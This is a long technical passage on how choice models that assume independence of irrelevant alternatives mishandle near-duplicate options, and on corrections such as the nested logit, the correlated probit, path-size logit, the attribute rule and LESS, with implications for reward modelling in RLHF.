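Xu and colleagues explain the result with slightly different numbers, one of which is wrong. They say that if an annotator picks the concise answer from a pair with probability 2/5, IIA implies a probability of 2/3 when there are three informative answers. The odds would actually fall from 2:3 to 2:9, giving a probability of 2/11. The figure of 2/3 is correct for the opposite calculation, where the concise answer gets 2/5 of the choices against three informative ones and a Boltzmann fit predicts its share of wins in pairs. The mistake doesn't affect the experiment.

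### How far the experiment generalises

The experiment shows that a neural reward model makes the predicted error when the choices come from a dichotomy model, but not that people choose this way. The researchers fixed the split between concise and informative tastes at 30 to 70 and told GPT-4 which taste to adopt, so the number of informative answers was unlikely to change their total share of the choices.

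Real annotators might care about differences between the three GPT-4 answers. If each answer gave them an independent chance of finding one they loved, as with the flats in the south of the city, IIA would be correct and the three answers would together win 87.5 percent of the choices. If annotators were indifferent between the three, they would together win only 70 percent. The reversal requires a total below 75 percent, so annotators would have to see the three answers as nearly the same. Between 75 and 87.5 percent, the reward gap would have the right sign but be too small.

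The results are also limited because they come from one prompt, though Xu and colleagues say others gave similar results, and from models that are now several generations old. The researchers chose the ratio of one to three, whereas ordinary sampling would produce varying mixtures. Xu and colleagues released the paper in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's page for it lists no journal or conference. No one seems to have published a repetition of the experiment with human annotators.

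Language models can also violate IIA in ways unrelated to duplicates, which makes them doubtful substitutes for people in such tests. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes this in a study of how language models answer World Values Survey questions. In one example, a model asked how important family is assigns a probability of 84 percent to "very important" and 7 percent to "not very important". When the researcher removes the option "not at all important", which had hardly any probability, these figures change to 75 and 15 percent. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" therefore fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

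This example also violates regularity, because adding the option "not at all important" raises the probability of "very important" from 75 to 84 percent. No random utility model with fixed values could describe this, no matter how it handled similarity between options.

A developer who uses a language model as a judge can check for effects of this kind. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses a test in which the judge sees responses A and B twice, once with a third response C and once with D instead. The judge fails if it prefers A to B in one set and B to A in the other. The test catches only complete reversals, so it would miss the shift in the survey example.

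### Splitting top choices into pairs does not help

Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer could convert each choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices. They say this might be more robust but may have other flaws. Whether it works depends on what the annotators report. If they give full rankings, A1 is above B in 60 percent of them, and the implied pairs lead to the correct weight of 2/3.

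But if annotators report only their favourite, converting their choices to pairs doesn't change the weights. The pairs compare the favourite only with each of the other options. A1 beats B in the 30 percent of cases where someone picks A1, and B beats A1 in the 40 percent where someone picks B, so the pairs again give B 4/3 of the weight of A1. In the Oppenheimer experiment, the same conversion would again give the GPT-3.5 answer 9/7 of the weight of a GPT-4 answer.

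The failure condition also stays the same. In a set with j majority-type responses out of k, a majority-type winner counts as k − j wins over minority-type responses, and a minority-type winner counts as j wins over majority-type responses. If the rewards start out equal, the minority's category gains when p(k − j) is less than (1 − p)j on average, which simplifies to p < F(ζ). To avoid the error, the developer has to ask people for separate comparisons or complete rankings.

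Developers usually collect pairs or split complete rankings into pairs, so standard practice is fairly safe from this error. Early work by Ziegler and colleagues was more exposed because it fitted the Boltzmann rule to choices of the best of four responses. Xu and colleagues mention that such data can also come from customer-service tools that suggest several replies to a human agent. The agent picks one or writes her own, and the choice becomes training data. Several of the suggestions may well mean the same thing.

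Recent methods still use the affected losses, but duplicates don't always cause trouble in them. Hong and colleagues train on one response that meets all the requirements and three that don't. The good response wins every time by construction, so near-duplicates among the bad ones can't reverse the order. Katkuri and colleagues fit whole rankings of robot images while collecting only one new trajectory per round, so some images are probably near-duplicates, but a single vision model ranks them all by progress on the task. The reversals above arise because the choosers disagree and duplicates share the same supporters, and one judge applying one criterion leaves less disagreement to distort.

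Xu and colleagues' proofs about reward models cover choice sets of every size from three up, though Procaccia and colleagues describe the results as mainly about dichotomy models and three-way comparisons. The proofs do assume a population of two sharply divided types, and nobody knows how common such populations are.

Giving up larger sets would have a cost as well, because they contain information about duplicates that pairs lack. For random utility models, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the identity

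P(x first, y second, z third) = P(y beats z in a pair) − P(y is the best of the three).

In the example, B beats A2 in 40 percent of pairwise choices and is the favourite in 40 percent of three-way choices, so the order A1, B, A2 has probability zero. By the same argument, so does A2, B, A1. Nobody places B between A1 and A2, which makes them clones in Tideman's sense. This cannot be inferred from the pairwise choices alone or the three-way choices alone, because each set also fits a population that satisfies IIA. The distortion comes from fitting the Boltzmann rule to the larger sets, and a model that does not assume IIA could make good use of them.

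### Methods that use log-probability as the reward

Some training methods fail even when people compare only two responses at a time. One is inclusive learning, which Xu and some of her co-authors had proposed earlier. It aims for a language model that reflects the variety of people's preferences, so that if 60 percent of people prefer one category, the model produces it 60 percent of the time. The language model also serves as its own reward model, and the reward of a response x is log π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the model generates x. For a person who picks y from the set S, the loss is

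−log(π(y) / Σ π(x)), summing over every x in S,

plus a penalty for departing from the original model.

Suppose every comparison is between one response from the first category and one from the second, and 60 percent of people pick the first. If we ignore the penalty, the loss is lowest when each response in the first category is 1.5 times as probable as each response in the second. If the first category contains 10 equally likely responses and the second contains n, the model produces a response from the first category with probability 15/(15 + n). This equals 60 percent when n is 10 but falls towards zero as n grows.

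Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has the same weakness. For each comparison its loss is

max(0, δ − log(π(preferred)/π(rejected))),

so it asks for the preferred response to be ahead by at least a margin δ in log-probability. As long as the majority's response is ahead by less than δ, increasing its lead reduces the loss for 60 percent of the comparisons and increases it for 40 percent. The lead therefore grows until it reaches δ, where the majority's comparisons have no loss left to reduce. Each response in the first category ends up exp(δ) times as probable as each one in the second. The table shows the probability that the model then produces the first category, which has 10 responses.

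| Responses in the second category | Inclusive learning | SLiC with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.0% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 13.0% | 21.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Both methods learn the right order for every pair, and the error appears only when the model generates a response. Generating a response is in effect choosing from all possible responses, and both methods extend the pairwise odds to that full set under IIA, so a category of n responses again gets a bonus of log n. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the first category's share approaches zero as the second category grows, even with the penalty for departing from the original model.

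DPO avoids this problem when it learns from pairs, because its reward depends on the ratio π(x)/π₀(x) instead of π(x) alone. The original model has already divided its probability among the different wordings of each answer, so π₀ works like the starting weights in the previous section. If b = 1 and the original model produces the first category 80 percent of the time, training multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by 1.5, which raises that category's share to 86 percent. The result is the same whether the second category contains ten responses or a million, although the target of inclusive learning is 60 percent.

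Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning and SLiC to favour long responses, because there are many more ways to reword a long text than a short one without changing its meaning. Suppose people are comparing two ideas, and 60 percent prefer the first. The first idea takes one sentence, with three places where either of two words would do, and the second takes a paragraph with ten such places. The first idea then has 8 versions and the second has 1,024. If all the versions of an idea are equally likely, inclusive learning produces the first idea only 1.2 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues didn't test their prediction on a real language model, which might not spread its probability so evenly across versions.

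*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives SimPO, a method that needs no original model for comparison, from a similar reward, α log π(x) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The derivation covers both pairs and full rankings. With this reward, each response in the first category is 1.5^(1/α) times as probable as each one in the second, so a small α gives the majority more protection. At α = 0.1 the factor is about 58, and the model produces a response from the first category 85 percent of the time against 100 alternatives but only 5 percent against 10,000. The version of SimPO that developers use also divides the log-probability by response length, so these figures don't apply to it directly.

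## Choice models in which similar options share their noise

The Boltzmann rule mishandles near-duplicates because it gives every option independent noise, but a random utility model can let the noise be correlated across similar options. If a traveller likes the red bus more than usual today because she wants to look out of the window, she will like the blue bus more too. The noise on the two buses is then correlated, so a second bus adds little to the chance that some bus beats the train.

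### The nested logit

The nested logit is the simplest model with shared noise. The modeller sorts the options into groups, or nests, and each option shares part of its noise with the others in its group. At a temperature of 1, the probability of choosing option x from group g is

P(x) = P(g) · P(x | g), where

P(x | g) = exp(r(x)/λ) / Σ exp(r(y)/λ), summing over every y in g,

P(g) = exp(λ I(g)) / Σ exp(λ I(h)), summing over every group h,

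I(g) = log Σ exp(r(y)/λ), summing over every y in g.

I(g) is called the inclusive value, and λ I(g) acts as the reward of the whole group. The dissimilarity parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between groups. *Chapter 8 Nested Logit Model* points out that the derivation assumes nothing about the order in which a person decides, though it is convenient to think of her picking a group first and then an option.

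The total noise on each option is still Gumbel noise with the usual variance. The option's own part accounts for a fraction λ² of that variance and the shared part for 1 − λ², which is also the correlation between the noise on any two options in the group. At λ = 1 the options share no noise, and the model reduces to the Boltzmann rule.

For n buses that each have reward r, the group's reward λ I(g) is r + λ log n, so the bonus for copies shrinks from log n to λ log n. The table shows the effect when the train is as good as each bus.

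| λ | Correlation between buses | Train's share, two buses | Train's share, ten buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 41.4% | 24.0% |
| 1/4 | 0.94 | 45.7% | 36.0% |
| near 0 | near 1 | 50% | 50% |

With the right λ, the model also corrects learned rewards. In the previous section, 60 percent of people preferred A1 and A2 to B, and the top choices split 30, 30 and 40 percent. If A1 and A2 form a group, fitting these choices gives B a weight of 2^λ/1.5 relative to each of them. This weight is 1.33 at λ = 1 and approaches the correct value of 0.67 as λ falls to zero. For any λ below 0.58, the model correctly ranks B below A1 and A2.

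The developer can't work out which λ to use from the top choices alone, because every λ fits them perfectly with a suitable reward for B. Every λ also fits the pairwise comparisons between the three responses. The developer needs both kinds of data to see that λ is near zero.

### Choosing the groups

IIA still holds in parts of the nested logit. The odds between two buses in the same group don't depend on what else is available. The odds of the train against a bicycle, which is in a different group, don't change when someone adds a bus. IIA fails only when the change affects a group that contains only one of the two options. For example, adding a blue bus changes the odds of the train against the red bus.

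*Chapter 8 Nested Logit Model* gives an example in which 65 percent of commuters drive alone, 15 percent share a car, 10 percent take the bus and 10 percent take light rail. Light rail then improves until its share reaches 19 percent. The table shows where the nine extra percentage points come from under the Boltzmann rule and under a nested logit that groups bus and light rail with λ = 1/2.

| Source of new rail passengers | Boltzmann rule | Nested logit |
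|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Sharing a car | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Bus | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The chapter cites evidence that most new light rail passengers would come from buses and shared cars. The nested logit's prediction is closer to this for buses, but it still predicts that four times as many people would switch from driving alone as from shared cars, because IIA holds between those two options. A modeller could put shared cars, buses and light rail in one large group, with a tighter group for buses and light rail inside it.

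She therefore has to know the groups in advance or search for them. According to the chapter, there are 3 possible groupings of three options, 25 of four and 235 of five, including groups within groups. For ten options there are about 282 million. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a proof by Benson and colleagues that the number of statistical tests needed to recover the groups from data grows at least with the square of the number of options. Some sets have no natural groups, such as the row of 21 paths from earlier, where neighbouring paths are similar but the outermost paths are not.

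When the groups are known, we can estimate from data how much noise their options share. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* fits the model to 452 decisions by Japanese firms about where in Europe to set up production, with 57 regions grouped by country. A single λ for all countries was estimated at 0.85 and barely improved on the Boltzmann rule. Separate values fitted much better, ranging from 0.18 for the Netherlands to 0.86 for the United Kingdom, so firms seem to have regarded Dutch regions as close substitutes and British ones as nearly distinct.

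Hensher and Greene explain that researchers still use the nested logit, even though less restrictive models exist, because it is relatively easy to estimate and has a closed form.

### The correlated probit

The correlated probit does not require options to be sorted into groups. It uses Thurstone's normal noise but gives each pair of options its own correlation, so neighbouring paths in a row can share most of their noise while the two at the ends share little. The modeller must estimate an average reward for each option and a covariance matrix for the noise.

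For the train and two buses, with equal average rewards, equal variances and a correlation of c between the buses, the train's share is

1/4 + arcsin((1 + c)/2) / (2π).

At c = 0.75 this is 42.0 percent, close to the nested logit's 41.4 percent at the same correlation. In general, the probability of choosing one option out of n is an integral over n − 1 dimensions, which a computer has to approximate.

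A second drawback of the probit is its number of parameters. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues count n(n + 3)/2 for the probit and n for the logit, so ten options require 65 parameters instead of 10, and fifty require 1,325 instead of 50. Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering (2020), in *Scalable Bayesian estimation in the multinomial probit model*, reduce the number by building the correlations from a few common factors. With one factor, the covariance matrix for 50 products needs 98 numbers instead of 1,225. Their model predicted purchases better than earlier probit models in data with 50 products, and about as well in data with six.

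Fitting a probit has become much faster. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) fitted one to a million choices among 20 options in about 28 minutes, in *Scalable Variational Inference for Multinomial Probit Models under Large Choice Sets*. The previous best method of this kind took roughly 36 times as long, or about 17 hours. A language model can write far more than 20 different responses, so a developer would have to calculate the correlations from features of the responses instead of estimating each one separately.

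### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a model of how people choose. Each option has aspects, such as running on rails or being red, and each aspect has a weight. A person considers the aspects that some but not all of the remaining options have, and picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. She eliminates every option without that aspect and repeats until one option is left.

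Suppose the train has one aspect with weight 1. The two buses share an aspect with weight 1 − b, and each also has its own aspect with weight b. Choices between any two of the options then split 50–50. When all three run, the weights add up to 2 + b, because the shared aspect counts only once however many buses have it. The person therefore takes the train with probability 1/(2 + b), which is one third if the buses have nothing in common (b = 1) and approaches one half as b falls to zero.

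At b = 0.41 the train keeps a 41.4 percent share, as in the nested logit with λ = 1/2. With ten buses, however, its share is 17.5 percent under elimination by aspects and 24.0 percent under the nested logit. Two models can therefore give the same probabilities for every choice among three options but different ones for larger sets.

The general form of the model is impractical. Any subset of the options might share an aspect, so the number of parameters grows exponentially with the number of options, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note. Ten options require 1,021 parameters. A modeller can list the aspects herself, as in the attribute rule that LESS builds on, but then she again has to know in advance what makes options similar.

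### From a choice to a ranking

All three models are random utility models, so each gives a ranking if a person draws her noise once and sorts the options by value. For elimination by aspects, this amounts to drawing a random order of the aspects with Plackett–Luce probabilities. The person ranks options that have the first aspect above those that lack it, breaks ties by the second aspect, and so on.

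A modeller could instead have the person make a fresh choice at every stage, but when options share noise, this gives different ranking probabilities. In the nested logit with λ = 1/2, the train comes second in 17.2 percent of rankings if the person sorts, and in 29.3 percent if she chooses afresh. After she has put the red bus first, a fresh choice gives the train and the blue bus equal chances, because it doesn't take her first pick as evidence that she likes buses. As λ approaches zero and the buses become near-duplicates, the share of rankings in which the train separates them falls to 0 with sorting, but only to 25 percent with fresh choices.

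Sorting makes the probabilities harder to calculate. If every group has the same λ, a nested-logit ranking is a Plackett–Luce ranking in which one random factor multiplies all the weights in a group, so the group's options tend to move up or down the ranking together. The modeller has to average over these factors to get the probability of a ranking. For the probit, the probability of a ranking of k options requires an integral over k − 1 dimensions, as does the probability of a single choice from those options.

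### Why pairs can hide correlation

Suppose again that the train and the two buses have equal average rewards and normal noise with equal variances. The table shows what happens as the correlation between the two buses' noise rises.

| Correlation between buses | Train beats the red bus in a pair | Train is the best of three | Train ranks between the buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
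| 0.5 | 50% | 38.5% | 23.0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 44.9% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The pairwise comparisons are the same in every row. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such comparisons also fail to determine the probit when rewards are unequal. This is probably because a probit for n options has n − 2 more unknowns than there are pairs, even leaving aside shifts and changes of scale. In the main case of their proof, they change an average reward slightly and then adjust the variances and covariances to restore every pairwise probability.

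Pairwise comparisons can still provide some information about correlation when the rewards differ and the modeller knows more about the structure. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the red bus to the train and 50 percent prefer the blue bus to the train. The Boltzmann rule predicts that 60 percent will prefer red to blue. A nested logit with the buses in one group and λ = 1/2 predicts 69 percent, because less noise obscures the difference when people compare two buses.

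To prove that three-way data do determine the model, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues start with three options. Only differences between values matter, so a point on a plane can represent each person. Each pair of options ties along a line, and the three lines cut the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. The proof then stretches the plane so that the noise is spread equally in all directions. The pairwise probabilities now give each line's distance from the centre of the distribution, and the probabilities of the wedges then determine the angles between the lines. In the table, the wedges in which the train ranks between the buses are 60 degrees wide at a correlation of 0 but only 18 degrees wide at 0.9. For more options, the proof combines the results for different triples, which must agree on any pair they share.

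They call these data "best-of-three", but the proof uses pairwise choices as well as favourites, because it gets the ranking probabilities from the identity in the previous section. Favourites alone are not enough if there are only three options in all, since they supply two independent numbers and the model has four unknowns.

The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Chidambaram and colleagues for the argument that pairwise comparisons can also be insufficient when a population contains hidden types of people, which is a reason to collect richer feedback. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous pairwise comparisons cannot reveal which option has the higher average reward across types. Suppose 60 percent of people favour A by 2 units of reward and 40 percent favour B by 4. B has the higher average, but people pick A in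 53.6 percent of comparisons, just as they would if everyone favoured A by 0.14.

### How much data the estimator needs

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues turn their proof into an estimator. It asks people to rank sets of three, estimates a small covariance matrix for each set and joins the pieces. It needs only about n² different sets, although there are about n³/6. For every average reward and covariance to be within ε of the truth, it is enough to have a number of rankings proportional, apart from logarithmic terms, to

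n² / (ε² γ²⁴),

where γ is a lower bound on the probability of every order of every three options. They also prove that any estimator needs at least about n²/ε² observations. Doubling the number of options or halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data.

The factor γ²⁴ makes the formula useless for planning a study. Three options have six orders, so γ is at most 1/6, and 1/γ²⁴ is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The guarantee is also weakest for near-duplicates. With a correlation of 0.9 in the example above, each order that puts the train between the buses has a probability of 5 percent, which makes the bound almost 3 trillion times larger than with no correlation. For exact copies the probability is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply. The amount of data actually needed may be far smaller, since the paper's lower limit doesn't involve γ, but the theorem doesn't show how much data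 it takes to learn that two options are nearly the same.

### Experiments with correlated rewards

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted the models by maximum likelihood in their experiments, so the results don't test the estimator from the proof. Each test used six options that one person had ranked or rated. Given the person's order for four of them, the model predicted which of the other two she preferred. A correlated probit can use the order of the first four to make this prediction, but a Boltzmann model can't, because it draws independent noise for each option.

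The first data came from simulated people with probit preferences. The table shows the median percentage of correct predictions.

| Average rewards | Noise | Boltzmann | Probit from pairs | Probit from three-way data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Independent | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal | Random correlations | 50 | 51 | 67 |
| Equal | Covariances of +1 or −1 | 50 | 50 | 79 |
| Random | Independent | 70 | 66 | 70 |
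| Random | Random correlations | 63 | 68 | 71 |
| Random | Covariances of +1 or −1 | 79 | 95 | 95 |

With equal rewards, the probit trained on pairs did no better than guessing, as the theory predicts. With unequal rewards, training on pairs sometimes helped a lot. But when the noise was independent, the probit trained on pairs estimated correlations that didn't exist and did worse than the Boltzmann model.

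The gains almost vanished on real preferences for sushi, jokes and films. Across 16 combinations of dataset and features, the probit trained on three-way data matched the Boltzmann model to the nearest point in 14, did two points better in one (68 against 66 percent, on sushi) and one point worse in another. The probit trained on pairs did worse than both in all 16. In a rerun with only three observations per person for training, the Boltzmann model was level with the three-way probit or up to two points ahead. These results support the abstract's claim of "improved personalization" only for one sushi dataset. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the improvement modest and attribute its small size to large differences in average reward, which make many preferences easy to predict without correlations.

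The probit found similar options without anyone specifying the groups in advance. On Netflix ratings, it estimated a correlation of 0.57 between the two *Kill Bill* films and 0.66 between the first two *Lord of the Rings* films. But it also estimated 0.66 between *American Beauty* and *Being John Malkovich*, which are not copies of each other. The correlation measures whether the same people like two options, and options can appeal to the same people without being near-duplicates.

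Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues asked which two kinds of sushi a restaurant should offer if each customer takes the one she likes better. The Boltzmann model picked two kinds of tuna, while the three-way probit paired one kind of tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna. More people in the test group found their favourite on the probit's menu, although the probit was only two points better at predicting their pairwise preferences.

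## Discounting similar trajectories

A probit model allows neighbouring paths to have correlated noise, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many paths. A faster approach keeps the Boltzmann formula and lowers the weight of any option that resembles others in the set. Transport researchers needed such a correction early, because different routes through a road network often share most of their roads.

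### Overlapping routes

Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, consider a commuter with three equally fast routes. Route 1 shares no road with the others, while routes 2a and 2b differ only on a short stretch. The Boltzmann rule gives each route a third of the choices, however short that stretch is. As the stretch shrinks, we would expect the shares to approach 50 percent for route 1 and 25 percent each for routes 2a and 2b.

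Path-size logit corrects this by multiplying the exponential of each route's reward by a size S:

P(i) = S(i) exp(r(i)) / Σ S(j) exp(r(j)), where S(i) = Σ (l/L) · (1/n).

The sum for S(i) runs over the sections of road in route i, where l is the section's length, L is the length of the whole route, and n is the number of routes in the choice set that use the section. A section that two routes share therefore counts half towards the size of each.

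Suppose routes 2a and 2b share 90 percent of their length. Each has a size of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55, and route 1 has a size of 1. Route 1 then gets 1/(1 + 0.55 + 0.55), or 48 percent of the choices instead of 33 percent, and routes 2a and 2b get 26 percent each.

Cascetta and colleagues had proposed a forerunner, C-logit, in 1996. It subtracts a "commonality factor" from each route's reward:

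CF(i) = b log Σ (Lᵢⱼ / √(Lᵢ Lⱼ))^γ, summing over every route j in the set, including i itself.

Here Lᵢⱼ is the length that routes i and j have in common, and b and γ are coefficients that the modeller estimates or fixes in advance. The table shows route 1's share under both corrections, with b = 1.

| Length that 2a and 2b share | Path size | C-logit, γ = 1 | C-logit, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
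| 50% | 40.0% | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| 90% | 47.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire note that the two corrections agree at the extremes and differ in between. If all routes are equally long and γ = 1, path size averages 1/n over the length of a route, where n is the number of routes that use each section, while C-logit averages n and then takes the reciprocal. The results differ only when more routes use some sections of a route than others.

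Both corrections act like the starting weights from the section on near-duplicates, except that the modeller recomputes them for every choice set, which is how they avoid IIA. For example, if route 2b closes, route 2a's size rises from 0.55 to 1, and the odds between 2a and route 1 change.

### Bad routes and shared train rides

Duncan, Watling and colleagues (2020), in *Path Size Logit Route Choice Models*, say that corrections of this kind are the most common in practice because they are quick to compute and easy to estimate. They also describe a serious weakness, which is that every route in the set counts equally towards n, even one that nobody would take.

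Suppose there are two equally good routes, A and B, and a third that shares 90 percent of B's length before making an enormous detour. Hardly anyone takes the third route, so a commuter should choose A and B about equally often. But the overlap cuts B's path size to 0.55, so path-size logit gives A 65 percent and B 35 percent. The prediction therefore depends on whether the program that lists the routes includes a useless one.

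Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire's version of the formula reduces this effect by counting a route j as L*/Lⱼ instead of 1, where L* is the length of the shortest route. However, a completely separate route twice as long as the shortest then has a size of 2, an undeserved bonus. Ramming's 2002 version avoids this by weighting route k's contribution to the size of route i by (cᵢ/cₖ)^λ, where c is the cost of a route. Duncan and colleagues report that the best estimates of λ tend to be very large, which makes the model too sensitive to small differences in cost. At λ = 400, a route that costs 2.00 counts more than seven times in the size of an overlapping route that costs 2.01.

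Duncan and colleagues instead weight the contribution by Pₖ/Pᵢ, the ratio of the two routes' choice probabilities. The detour then hardly affects B, and the split between A and B returns to almost 50–50. Because the sizes and probabilities now depend on each other, a computer has to search for consistent values.

All these formulas assume that travellers dislike overlap or at least don't count overlapping routes as separate. In *Modeling Overlap in Multimodal Route Choice*, Hoogendoorn-Lanser and Bovy (2007) found that for public transport, overlap near the traveller's home or destination made a route less attractive, but overlap on the main train ride made it more attractive. One possible reason is that a shared train ride lets the traveller put off deciding how to continue. In *Perception of overlap in multi-modal urban transit route choice*, Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2021) describe earlier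 research on urban transit as inconclusive.

Overlap can therefore indicate that two routes share their noise, or it can change how good a route is. *Path Size and Overlap in Multi-modal Transport Networks* makes a similar distinction within path-size logit. It treats the basic form as an approximation to correlated noise, but treats an extended form that favours the shorter of two overlapping routes as a new decision mechanism.

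### The attribute rule

Path size requires a map that shows which roads the routes have in common. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, propose a rule for options of any kind, which they call the attribute rule. A person first picks an attribute, with probability proportional to its value, from all the attributes that occur in the choice set. She then picks one of the options that have this attribute. The probability of choosing option x from set S is

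P(x | S) = Σ [w(a) / W(S)] · [h(a, x) / H(a, S)],

where the sum runs over the attributes a that x has. The value of an attribute is w(a), and W(S) is the total value of all attributes in the set. The intensity h(a, x) says how strongly x has attribute a and is usually 0 or 1, while H(a, S) is the total intensity of a over all the options in S.

Under this rule, adding exact duplicates of an option doesn't change the probability of choosing any other option. Suppose the attribute "bus" has value 3 and the attribute "train" has value 2. With one bus and one train, a traveller takes the bus 60 percent of the time. With three buses that differ only in colour, she still picks "bus" 60 percent of the time and then chooses among the three with equal probability, so each bus gets 20 percent and the train still gets 40. If no two options share an attribute, choosing an attribute determines the option,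 and the rule reduces to Luce's.

The rule also covers partial overlap. In an example from Gul and colleagues, airline R flies to two destinations, S only to the first and T only to the second, and a traveller values the destinations equally. Choosing between R and S, she picks the second destination half the time and must fly with R. The other half, she picks the first destination and flies with either airline equally often, so R gets 75 percent. R also gets 75 percent against T. When all three are available, R gets 50 percent, whereas Luce's rule predicts 60. Gul and colleagues say that no version of elimination by aspects comes close to these probabilities. With the destinations as aspects, a traveller choosing between R and S would ignore the first destination, because both airlines serve it, and always take R.

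Gul and colleagues prove that, if the collection of options is rich enough, two conditions imply the attribute rule. The first is that removing a duplicate doesn't affect the probabilities of options that don't overlap with it. The second is that a form of Luce's independence holds between sets of options that don't overlap. They also prove that every attribute rule is a random utility model and that attribute rules can approximate any random utility model as closely as we like.

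In their theory, an option's attributes depend on who is choosing. If a traveller cares about colour, a red bus and a blue bus aren't duplicates, however similar they are mechanically. A researcher therefore has to infer the attributes from people's choices, which is hard when the options are movements of a robot arm.

### From the attribute rule to LESS

Bobu and colleagues derive LESS from the attribute rule in two steps. First, they treat a trajectory's whole feature vector as its only attribute and set the value of this attribute to the exponential of its reward. The intensity is 1 if a trajectory has exactly these features and 0 otherwise. The attribute rule then becomes

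P(ξ) = [exp(r(ξ)) / Σ exp(r(φ))] · [1 / n(ξ)],

where the sum runs over the distinct feature vectors φ in the set, and n(ξ) is the number of trajectories whose features are identical to those of ξ. If no two trajectories have the same features, this is the Boltzmann rule. If several do, they count as one option and share its probability equally.

Exact matches are rare among real movements, and two paths that differ by a millimetre would count as completely distinct. In the second step, Bobu and colleagues therefore replace the exact match with a similarity s(ξ, ξ′) that is highest when the features agree and declines as they move apart. The count n(ξ) becomes a sum of similarities,

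D(ξ) = Σ s(ξ, ξ′), summing over every trajectory ξ′ in the set, including ξ,

and the choice probability becomes

P(ξ) = [exp(r(ξ)) / D(ξ)] / Σ [exp(r(ξ′)) / D(ξ′)].

A trajectory's weight is the exponential of its reward, divided by its total similarity to all trajectories, including itself. This has the same form as C-logit with b = 1, but uses feature similarity instead of shared length.

The second step departs from part of the theory behind the attribute rule. If a person picked a feature vector and then picked a trajectory with probability proportional to its similarity to those features, she would sometimes end up with a neighbour of the trajectory the features came from. LESS leaves out these cases and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. It therefore no longer describes a two-stage choice, the proof that attribute rules are random utility models doesn't apply to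 it, and it can violate regularity.

When trajectories form a continuum, D(ξ) is an integral that estimates the density ρ(φ) of available trajectories around the features of ξ. Dividing by this density removes the log ρ(φ) term that the Boltzmann rule implicitly adds to the reward of trajectories resembling many others.

### Four paths around an obstacle

In the opening example, with one path on the left of an obstacle and three similar ones on the right, let the similarity of a path to itself be 1, the similarity between any two right-hand paths be c, and the similarity between the two sides be 0. The left path then has D = 1 and each right-hand path has D = 1 + 2c, so the probability of going left is

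1 / (1 + 3/(1 + 2c)) = (1 + 2c) / (4 + 2c).

This is 25 percent if the right-hand paths have nothing in common (c = 0), 48 percent if c = 0.9, and 50 percent if the paths are identical.

Bobu and colleagues calculate similarity with a bell-shaped function of the distance between feature vectors, known as a Gaussian kernel:

s(ξ, ξ′) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / (2σ²)).

The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two trajectories must be to count as different. The factor in front cancels from the choice probabilities, so we can still treat a trajectory's similarity to itself as 1.

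The kernel avoids the jumps in probability that come from merging paths within a fixed distance. In the earlier example, widening the gap between two right-hand paths from 9 to 11 centimetres lowered the left path's probability from 50 to 33 percent. With LESS and a bandwidth of 10 centimetres, the same change lowers it only from 45.5 to 43.6 percent.

But the bandwidth still has to suit the distances between the paths. Suppose the only feature is where a path passes the obstacle. The left path passes 1 metre left of the centre, and the others pass 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres right of it.

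| Bandwidth | Probability of the left path |
|---|---|
| 1 cm | 25.0% |
| 5 cm | 28.2% |
| 10 cm | 38.5% |
| 50 cm | 49.3% |
| 1 m | 42.4% |
| 3 m | 27.1% |
| 10 m | 25.2% |

When the bandwidth is very small, each path is similar only to itself, so every D is the same and cancels. When the bandwidth is very large, every path is similar to every other, so every D is almost the same. On any finite set of distinct trajectories, the rule therefore reduces to the Boltzmann rule at both extremes. The correction works when the bandwidth is large compared with the gaps within a group of similar paths and small compared with the distance between groups.

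### The rule for choosing the bandwidth

Bobu and colleagues set the bandwidth automatically. They take a finite sample of trajectories and choose the σ that maximises

Σ log D(ξ), summing over every trajectory ξ in the sample.

They describe this as maximising the likelihood of the sample under a kernel density estimate, which is a smooth curve made by placing a small bell curve on each data point and adding them up. As printed, the rule has no maximum, because D(ξ) includes the similarity of ξ to itself. That similarity is 1/(σ√(2π)), since the distance is zero, and it grows without limit as σ shrinks. A small enough σ can therefore always raise the likelihood further, by turning the curve into a row of taller spikes at the data points.

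For the four paths above, with distances in metres, the objective rises from 0.1 at a bandwidth of 1 metre to 7.4 at 10 centimetres, 14.7 at 1 centimetre and 24.0 at 1 millimetre. Following the rule literally would therefore push σ towards zero, where LESS becomes the Boltzmann rule it was meant to replace. Since the two gave different results in the experiments, the code presumably left out the self-similarity or searched only above some minimum bandwidth.

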